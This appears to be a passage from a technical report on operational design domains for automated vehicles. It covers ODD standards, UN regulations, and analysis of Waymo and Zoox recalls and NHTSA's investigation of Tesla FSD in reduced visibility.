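Published taxonomies give manufacturers a vocabulary for this work. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, sorted operating conditions into three groups for the British standards body BSI. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as roads, junctions and tunnels; environmental conditions cover weather, light and radio connections; and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle's own speed. This document, PAS 1883, contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sets requirements for the hierarchy of conditions and the format of an ODD definition. BSI's *Operational design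 domain* (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard.

Under the 2020 scheme, a developer who permits a broad category must ensure that the system can handle everything in it. For example, the scheme lists five types of roundabout, from mini to large, each with or without traffic lights. A developer who permits roundabouts without specifying which kinds has promised that the system can handle all ten combinations.

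Each entry needs a permitted value and some way for the car to find out whether the value holds. For a motorway lane-keeping system, a few entries might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted value | How the car could check | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway with a central barrier | Satellite position and a map | An outdated map, or a parallel road |
| Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Camera | A sealed crack that looks like a line |
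| Sunlight | No sun ahead at less than 10° above the horizon | Clock, position and heading | A reflection from a wet road |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Calibrated rain sensor | Spray from a lorry |

The sunlight entry would have excluded the winter street where the camera missed a pedestrian. Khastgir classifies daylight by the sun's height and by whether the sun is in front of the car, behind it or to one side. A car can calculate both without observing the sky, but its driving system may then stay off even when thick cloud blocks the sun.

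PAS 1883 requires an automated driving system to monitor the attributes of its ODD, but sets no requirements for how. The ISO standard and the scope of the revised guide in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* also leave out monitoring requirements. The developer therefore has to work out the third column of the table, and an ODD can follow the standard's format while including conditions that the car cannot detect.

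### Replacing "light rain" with a limit

Khastgir suggests that light rain means less than 2.5 millimetres per hour (mm/h). The measured rate depends on the time and area over which rainfall is measured, and PAS 1883 requires a developer to state both. If a shower of 10 mm/h lasts one minute and the next four minutes are dry, the rainfall averages 2 mm/h over the five minutes, which is light, but 10 mm/h over the first minute, which falls in the band for heavy rain. Whether a car limited to light rain is inside its ODD would therefore depend on the averaging period.

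The area over which rainfall is averaged matters for the same reason. Rainfall can change within tens of metres, but a weather radar averages it over a whole grid cell, so a car may be in heavy rain while most of the cell is dry. A usable entry would therefore be "Rainfall at the vehicle averages less than 2.5 mm/h over every period of 60 seconds."

The averaging time also determines how soon the car detects a change in rainfall. A longer average gives a steadier reading but delays the response to a downpour, when the car has the least time to react. If rain of 3 mm/h starts after a dry spell, the one-minute average takes 50 seconds to reach the limit, and a car at 130 km/h travels 1.8 kilometres in that time. A downpour of 60 mm/h brings the one-minute average to the limit in 2.5 seconds, or 90 metres. With a ten-minute average, the same downpour takes 25 seconds, or 900 metres.

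The car also needs a way to measure rainfall. An ordinary windscreen sensor detects drops on the glass to control the wipers, but it does not measure millimetres per hour. The developer would have to calibrate it against a rain gauge at various speeds, because a moving windscreen meets more drops than a stationary one. If the calibrated reading can be wrong by 0.5 mm/h, the system has to respond at a reading of 2.0 mm/h to ensure that it operates only below 2.5 mm/h. It should become available again only at a lower reading, so that it does not switch on and off repeatedly in a passing shower.

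With such an entry, a tester can spray a track at 1.5 mm/h and then at 3 mm/h, and check that the system keeps driving at the first rate and hands over at the second. But the rainfall rate is only an indirect measure of sensor performance, which is what matters. Khastgir notes that the effect of rain may also depend on drop size, so two showers with the same rainfall rate could affect a camera or a lidar differently.

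### Why separate limits miss combinations

In one of Khastgir's examples, a system might be safe at 70 mph on a dry road but only at 40 mph in rain. A list with the entries "speed: up to 70 mph" and "rain: permitted" would allow 70 mph in the rain. Lowering the speed entry to 40 mph would remove that danger but also forbid driving faster on dry roads. The ODD needs a rule that makes the speed limit depend on rain.

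An annex to PAS 1883 describes the same ODD twice, as a checklist and in sentences. Both versions permit motorways, but only the sentences forbid them in rain, because the checklist had no place for that exception.

A prose description can also omit details that a checklist includes, as the annex shows with a second pair of descriptions, from an off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The checklist allows snow and standing water "small depths only", whereas the text allows both without mentioning depth. The text also permits rain of up to 10 mm/h without stating the interval or the area. An engineer could therefore make different decisions about the same standing water depending on which description they used. A developer can avoid this by keeping a single definition with explicit conditions that a computer can evaluate, and generating any checklist from it.

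An ODD with ten attributes of five bands each has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations, even if it is described in a better format. A developer could cover every pair of values from different attributes in simulation, because there are only 1,125. But the dangerous case may need three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet surface and worn lane markings.

### Deriving the domain from data

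Experts may not know in advance which combinations of conditions matter. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes constructing the ODD afterwards, from recorded conditions. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured quantities such as speed and rainfall. The developer supplies points that belong to the ODD, called anchors, and may also supply points known to lie outside it.

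Each anchor lends some of its membership to the conditions around it. In simplified form, anchor *i* gives a new condition *x* the value

αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2)

where dᵢ is the distance between them, with each quantity divided by a suitable scale. The value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the values from all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

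If two anchors each give 0.4, the result is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the result reaches a threshold.

Suppose the two anchors are 110 km/h on a dry road and 65 km/h in rain of 5 mm/h, with scales of 10 km/h and 1 mm/h and a threshold of 0.5. Driving at 105 km/h in drizzle of 0.5 mm/h scores 0.78, so it is inside the domain. Driving at 110 km/h in rain of 5 mm/h scores almost zero, although a checklist that limited speed and rain separately to those values would permit it. The point halfway between the anchors, 87.5 km/h in 2.5 mm/h, scores 0.007. A method that draws the smallest convex shape around the data would include that point without any evidence for it.

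If a point known to lie outside the domain scores too high, the method shrinks the influence of the anchor that contributes most to the score, and repeats this until every such point is safely below the threshold. The same data produce the same region in any order, so an authority could reproduce a manufacturer's result. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case. They also prove that, under stated assumptions, the calibrated region converges in volume.

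On the road, the main difficulty would be deciding which records to use as anchors. A log shows that a car drove at 110 km/h in the rain, but not that doing so was acceptably safe. The method also removes near-duplicate records, and the number of visits does not affect the region's shape, so one uneventful trip through fog would extend the ODD as far as a thousand would. The visit counts remain available, and a developer would need them as evidence to claim a validated envelope.

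Christensen and colleagues used held-back permitted records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of permitted conditions. This protects availability, but including a condition that the system cannot handle is the more dangerous error. To guard against it, the method relies on the limited reach of each anchor and on outside points that someone has already recorded. The method works with continuous quantities, so a developer would still have to specify "motorway" separately. For these reasons, it looks more useful for finding gaps and hidden dependencies in an expert's ODD than for replacing the expert.

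### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts for automated driving systems in general, including those that need no driver. It adopted two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 was adopted under a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

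As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the draft becomes a regulation and enters into force on the day of its adoption.

The forum's vote establishes a global technical regulation but does not bind manufacturers. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each signatory is then expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into its national rules. A country that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum and explain why.

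Neither text prescribes a domain in the way that Regulation 157 does. The manufacturer describes the ODD and has to show that the system is safe in it. According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, the description must include:

- geographic limits
- road types, road conditions and speed limits
- weather and lighting
- other road users and the traffic context.

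These headings resemble those of PAS 1883. GlobalAutoRegs records that WMG, Khastgir's research group at the University of Warwick, proposed that the accompanying guidance should mention dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes. For example, a developer could note that rainfall and speed are linked without stating that 70 mph is too fast above a certain rainfall.

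The performance requirements are mostly qualitative. Sidley quotes one requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the texts, explained that the texts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring in service. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk", which is also the criterion in ISO 21448.

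Regulation 185 requires the safety case to explain how the manufacturer chose test scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", according to a passage quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage and presents the rule as vindicating its approach. The passage also requires the manufacturer to state its metrics and targets, but sets no target itself. One manufacturer might count every pair of conditions and another only single conditions, so the authority has to judge whether the chosen measure would have revealed the dangerous combinations.

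### Leaving the domain

An ODD belongs to a particular feature of the driving system. A car might have one feature for motorways and another for parking, and leaving the motorway would take only the first outside its ODD. Partly for this reason, a July 2026 proposal changed "the ADS" to "an ADS feature" in the guidance on operation outside the ODD, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

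At the boundary of its operating domain, what a feature must do depends on whether it relies on a person as its fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes both cases. A system with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over. If the person is missing or does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the regulations' term for a safe and controlled state. A feature without a fallback user must reach that state by itself.

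Road safety depends on how much time the handover allows. The system can warn the user well before a motorway exit because the exit is on the map, but a cloudburst may leave only seconds. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in September 2026 that a feature with a fallback user should go straight to the mitigated risk condition if too little time remains, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). They argue that an unprepared person might otherwise have to take control. The proposal is sound for a user who has been reading, but it relies more on the car's ability to stop safely in weather it was not designed for.

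Where the car should stop is also under discussion. Stopping in the lane is simple but leaves the car in the path of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE International proposed guidance requiring both kinds of feature to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Canada wanted manufacturers to list possible stopping places, such as the lane, the shoulder or a parking space. A British paper from September raised questions about what should happen next, including whether the feature should remain switched off and how a driverless feature should record an exit from its ODD.

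### When a new town lies within an old domain

Suppose a driverless taxi service may operate on town streets at up to 50 km/h, in daylight and in light rain. The operator wants to expand to a second town with the same kinds of street and weather. The ODD description fits both towns, but the validation evidence comes only from the first.

Negotiators have been working on guidance for expanding an automated driving system's use into a new area. Under the July 2026 wording, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the expansion might require no change to the ODD if the manufacturer has considered the conditions in the new area. If traffic laws or traffic behaviour there differ from those the system has shown it can comply with, the manufacturer must amend the safety case.

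WMG criticised an earlier version that depended on whether the new area brought new "behaviours or traffic flows". An ODD does not define traffic behaviour, so nobody could check that condition against it. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG proposed referring to traffic density and types of moving road user, and mentioning behaviour alongside traffic laws.

In the second town, trams would be a new type of road user, and twice as many cyclists would be a change in density. The manufacturer can compare both with the written ODD. If drivers there seldom stop at pedestrian crossings, the ODD may not show the difference, but the system's predictions about other cars could be wrong. Under the July wording, this would require an amended safety case.

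A manufacturer could follow this wording and still miss a change in risk if it considered only whether each condition was already permitted. As the low-sun calculation showed, a permitted condition that is more common in a new city can push the risk above the acceptance criterion. "Considering" the new area therefore has to include how often each condition occurs there. Waymo's practice of approving a release for named cities is stricter in this respect than a general ODD.

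The guidance is not final. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent a revised version to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### End-to-end models

Analysts could set limits for the motorway chauffeur's lane algorithm alone because it was a separate part of the system. An end-to-end model has no separate lane algorithm, since one large neural network turns sensor data into steering and braking commands.

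Operating limits can be difficult to apply even when a driver is watching. *UN Regulation No 171*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), covers Level 2 assistance systems. It defines "system boundaries" as "verifiable or measurable limits or conditions", set by the manufacturer, within which the system is designed to assist. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation from the Dutch vehicle authority, explain that end-to-end systems may not meet all of the regulation's requirements because it is sometimes impractical to hold such a model to specific limits, and traditional tests are hard to repeat with it.

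Some boundaries remain easy to enforce. Separate software can switch off an end-to-end model when the car leaves the motorway or rainfall exceeds 2.5 mm/h. Finding the right rainfall limit is harder, because engineers have to infer the effect of rain from the behaviour of the whole car and cannot trace it through a lane algorithm and a vehicle detector in turn.

A manufacturer whose new technology is incompatible with existing rules may apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation. It must explain why the technology conflicts with the rules and present test results that show at least an equivalent level of safety. Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe checks of the simulation tools, trials on tracks and public roads, and a "driving behaviour exam". The approval at first covers only one member state, and the authority continues to work with the manufacturer after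 granting it.

One argument for end-to-end models is that they may handle situations nobody listed in advance. For example, a model trained on whole journeys may respond sensibly to an unfamiliar road marking without a rule for it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's October 2026 paper lists flexible responses to traffic among the benefits of these models, along with lower cost because they depend less on high-definition maps. It also lists concerns about limited insight into the model's decisions, results that are difficult to reproduce, and trouble finding the cause of an accident.

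Flexibility is a reason to expect good performance in unlisted conditions, but it is not evidence of good performance. The event-free driving test from Clause 9 of ISO 21448 would provide some evidence, and it works for any architecture because it measures only what the car does. The test is less helpful after a failure, such as a misread road marking. The developer of a modular system can look for the component that misread the marking and test the repair. Developers usually repair an end-to-end model with more training, which can change the car's behaviour in conditions unrelated to markings. Doing without detailed maps also removes one of the few independent sources that can confirm what kind of road the car is on, although a simpler navigation map could still confirm this.

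Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. The UN group responsible for the next phase of Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

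## Robotaxi recalls: hazardous conditions found after release

However long a developer tests, a fleet in daily service will encounter conditions that the tests missed. In the United States, some of these discoveries become public because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events that led to the finding, and the remedy. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox filed several such reports in 2025 and 2026. These reports show outsiders some of the field observation that Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires.

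A recall of this kind does not have to take any cars off the road. Waymo and Zoox own their fleets, so they can update the software or block certain trips. An editor's note in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) corrects an earlier version that reported Waymo was withdrawing almost 4,000 cars.

### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

That recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, all able to use freeways without a driver. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones beside their lane into lanes where crews were working. The defect, as Waymo describes it, is that a car may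 enter a freeway construction zone and drive there at speed because it wrongly prioritises avoiding other hazards, fails to recognise the zone, or both.

| Date (2026) | What happened | In SOTIF terms |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries past ramp-closure signs | A triggering condition activates an insufficiency |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better measures for closures | Functional restriction |
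| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones | A second triggering condition |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has found and addressed the causes | Functional restriction |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | Evaluation of a field problem |
| 16–29 June | All affected cars receive new software | Modification of the system |
| From 25 June | Freeway service resumes | Release of the modified system |

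Waymo's description combines two insufficiencies. The first is a limit in perception, where the car does not recognise a construction zone. The second is in the planner, where the car detects the cones but weighs hazards wrongly and drives between them to keep clear of something else, perhaps because nobody specified that a closed lane is not an escape route. Better detection would not fix the second problem. Waymo does not state which of the seven cars had which problem, and it left the form's field for the cause empty.

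The triggering conditions also differed: the cars encountered a sign at a ramp in Phoenix, and cones next to a lane that was still open in the Bay Area. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where several lanes came together. A schedule of planned closures can keep a car away from a ramp, but it is less useful to a car already on the freeway, which has to interpret the cones in front of it.

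The June software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing makes a crash less severe if a car still enters a zone, but it may also create a new hazard, because a car that mistakes a few stray cones for a construction zone could brake on an open freeway and be hit from behind. Waymo also added measures to avoid planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one.

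Waymo's interim restriction kept its cars off freeways, although roadworks take up only a small part of any freeway network. A car that may not recognise roadworks cannot reliably follow a rule about them, but its map shows which roads are freeways. Waymo had used the same approach in a recall over flooded roads, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April, an empty car on a 40 mph road correctly detected water that it might not be able to cross, but wrongly drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo removed times and places with a raised risk of flooding from the system's "approved scope of operation". It did this with weather controls and map changes, which can take effect before a car comes near the water.

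### Whether a closed ramp was inside the operating domain

Waymo did not mention an operational design domain (ODD) in its freeway recall filing. The ODD clearly included freeways, since Waymo defined the recalled cars by their ability to drive on them. It is less clear whether the ODD also included closed ramps, and this affects what Waymo had to prove.

If construction zones were inside the ODD, Waymo had declared that its system could handle them, and the cars performed badly in permitted conditions. Waymo would then have to improve the driving and test it in many kinds of roadworks. If construction zones were outside the ODD, the system failed to recognise the ODD's limit. Waymo would not need evidence that its cars drive well through roadworks, but it would need evidence that a car detects a closure in time and has somewhere else to go, because excluding construction zones on paper would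 not have stopped any of the 13 entries.

The more convincing answer is that the ODD ends at the cones. An open freeway with a closure sign on one of its ramps is ordinary freeway driving, so an ODD that includes freeways has to include it. The lanes behind the cones are closed to all traffic and belong in no robotaxi's ODD. A car that enters them makes its mistake inside the ODD, before it reaches the danger outside. Validation for freeways therefore has to include evidence about closures, even if the developer never intends a car to drive through one. The boundary tests in UN Regulation 185 serve the same purpose.

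### Lifting the restriction, and its return

Waymo had committed to identifying and addressing the root causes before it resumed freeway service. The remedy was still a plan in the version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June. By the 2 July version, freeway service had been back for a week. It had resumed nine days after the first cars received the new software. Neither version describes the tests behind the decision to resume service.

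A numerical target would have made the decision easier to judge. For example, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters with closures, and no entries, to show with 95% confidence that a car enters at most one in 1,000 of the closures it meets. A fleet that is staying off freeways cannot collect these encounters in service, so they would have to come from simulation, test tracks and drives with a person at the wheel. They should include signs at ramps and cones beside open lanes, with other hazards close enough to push the car towards the closure. The tests should also include ordinary freeway driving, to measure how often the new software slows down unnecessarily.

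The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes one case in which three cars entered the same closure on US 101 on 5 November. On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

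California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV imposed the ban by changing Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo then left freeways in its other markets too. Within days, Waymo filed two new recalls, one over freeway construction closures and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Each covers 4,488 cars. Waymo has a remedy for the hand-signal problem but, as of 30 November, none for the closures beyond staying off freeways.

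In June, Waymo alone decided when its evidence was good enough. This time the DMV controls the permit, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction in California stays until the company has corrected the problems.

Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts cannot establish whether the June software helped, because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, the fleet has grown, and the June filing refers to "other events" that it does not count. However, cars still entered closures in the autumn, after the whole fleet had received the remedy. Either the June tests did not represent the closures that the cars would meet, or a later release undid some of the repair.

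The three cars on US 101 also show why such events are not independent. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at a confusing row of cones, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

### Smoke at a fire

The signs and cones on the freeways were visible, but smoke can hide a hazard from the sensors. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with a remote operator's guidance. Zoox reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that nobody had cordoned off the scene, and that firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes only after the car had backed out. Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars.

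Smoke degrades perception, as low sun does, but the car also has to detect the smoke itself because there may be people and hoses behind it. If the sensors get no usable return from inside the cloud, the planner cannot use an empty list of objects to judge whether the road is clear. The remedy was therefore to improve how the software detects smoke and responds to it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera-based system concerns the same problem of whether a car detects its own loss of visibility.

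In the meantime, Zoox restricted the function. The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 8 July, mentions stronger measures to avoid driving near active fires. This restriction is harder to enforce than a ban on freeways, because maps cannot show where fires will start and a car may reach one before anybody has reported it. Software that detects smoke covers such cases, and Zoox had it in all its cars by 15 July.

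Zoox found no other event of this kind, but that is little evidence of how often one would occur. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in a similar period is about 0.03 to 5.6. The event looks like part of a recurring problem if a developer classifies it under "emergency scenes" rather than "smoke". A week before the recall, the top US road-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

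### School buses and the August 2025 release

Waymo's freeway recall covers systems made from March 2022 onwards and does not tie the defect to any one software version. Its recall over school buses does. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped and then set off again too early, and this behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025. The chain was as follows:

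1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for the bus.
2. A new method of predicting what other road users intend leads the system to conclude that it is in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. An older feature, designed to keep the car from holding up such vehicles, makes it move on.
4. The car passes the bus while children may be crossing.

The older feature had been harmless in this situation until the release changed the predictions it received. A test of that feature alone would have given the same result before and after the release, and a test of the predictions might have shown an improvement. Only a test of the whole car at a stopped bus would have revealed the hazard. By Waymo's own account, a centrally built release changed how the system behaved in a familiar condition. Earlier versions may have passed school buses for other reasons.

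The cause would have been hard to find from event counts alone. Waymo released the software in August, as schools were reopening, and deployed it widely in mid-September. Stopped school buses became more common (raising p(c) in the risk formula) at the same time as the cars became worse at handling them (raising r(c)). Waymo's engineers could separate the two effects because they traced individual events back through the software.

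Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers noticed that such cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. That month, media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and began installing it across the fleet on 5 November, finishing on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case.

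The filing mentions no functional restriction in those eight weeks, though a simple one was available. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off students, a rule a car can follow using a clock. In November, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so. Government Technology quotes the district's description of one incident, in which a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

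### Violations after the fix

Waymo attributes 12 police citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. By 1 December, the Austin district alone counted 20 since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. By Waymo's count, then, at least eight of these had another cause or came after the fix.

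The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account of a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

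The November fix addressed cases in which the car wrongly determined that it was in the way. In January, a different chain of events led to the same hazard, and changing the priority rules would not have prevented it. The June remedy for construction zones also uses remote assistance, which again depends on a person reading a scene correctly from a distance. A safer design might require more than one answer before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves again, because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" only causes a short wait.

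Another Waymo vehicle passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix.

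That finding shows that the violations continued, but not that the fix had no effect, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 27 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly number fell from ten to three. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the actual total is not public and reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. Citations are also an incomplete measure, since the first known case in September 2025 did not lead to one.

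### The recalls beside the crash rate

In its most recent published comparison, from September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. An earlier company figure, in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, was 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. If human drivers would have had 200 serious crashes over the fleet's mileage, a 95% reduction leaves ten. The recalls do not contradict this large benefit. None of the freeway or school-bus events that Waymo reported in them involved a collision, so the comparison does not include them.

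A rare condition also barely changes an average over all driving. Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days amount to about 100 a year. If one in 100 led to a serious crash, the fleet would have 11 serious crashes instead of ten, and the reduction would be 94.5%. The extra risk would fall almost entirely on road workers, whom the DMV named in explaining its ban. Under ISO 21448, no single known scenario may lead to unreasonable risk, even if the average is good.

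People also pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, maintains in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. That may be true, but Waymo's filing shows that the August release was less safe at a stopped bus than the version it replaced, which a comparison with human drivers does not measure.

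### How often the cars got it right

Recall filings are strong evidence that a defect existed, because a company has little reason to invent one in its own product. They also record the dates, software versions and numbers of cars involved. However, they leave out the times a car met the same condition and handled it well. Without those, nobody can calculate r(c), the rate of harm or hazardous behaviour in a given condition.

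The failure rate behind the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents depends on how many closures the fleet met. If it met 200 freeway closures a day, it met 8,000 in those 40 days and failed at 1.4 in every 1,000; at 20 a day, it failed at 14 in every 1,000. At the lower rate, a car would have had a 2% chance of getting through 3,000 representative test encounters without entering a closed lane, and at the higher rate almost no chance. Waymo can estimate the number of closures from its driving logs. If a regulator asked for this figure with every recall, it could judge whether a remedy had reduced the failure rate or the cars had met fewer roadworks.

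## Detecting unfamiliar conditions: Tesla's cameras and a vision-based landing test

Like the Zoox robotaxi in smoke, a car with Tesla's driver-assistance system has to detect when it loses visibility. Private owners drive these cars, which far outnumber Zoox's robotaxis. NHTSA has been investigating the system since October 2024.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

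NHTSA first described the problem as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. By 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), it had narrowed the alleged defect to FSD's degradation detection system. This software should detect when the cameras see too little and then warn the driver. Tesla introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar.

The two functional insufficiencies here are a camera that cannot capture the road clearly in low sun and software that fails to detect the problem. The camera's limitation may be tolerable in a Level 2 car if the driver learns of it in time, but the driver gets no warning if the detection software also fails.

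NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and extends the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. At 100 km/h, a driver warned one second before impact has 28 metres in which to look up, understand the situation and brake. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

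Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and the other six would have happened anyway. Even the three might not have been prevented. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and its concerns extend to the updated version.

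According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If it works as described, it would remove glare as a triggering condition. It would help less in fog or dust, which stop much of the light from reaching the camera.

A driver who can see fog or a low sun may still need an alert, because a driver's eyes adapt to light differently from a camera and nobody can tell from the driver's seat which objects the software has lost. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The letter lists public statements that could have contributed to this, including one by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

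The same letter asks for the data that would show how well the software works:

- the time from when fog or glare comes into view to when the system detects it, and from detection to the alert
- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the threshold that separates them
- how many training images show fog, glare or dust
- the mileage that Tesla's cars cover each month with FSD and without it.

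NHTSA also wants the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. It asks what evidence led Tesla to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime in a 2024 update, since a quieter alert makes sense only if most alerts are false. It also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking caused the system to miss more real hazards.

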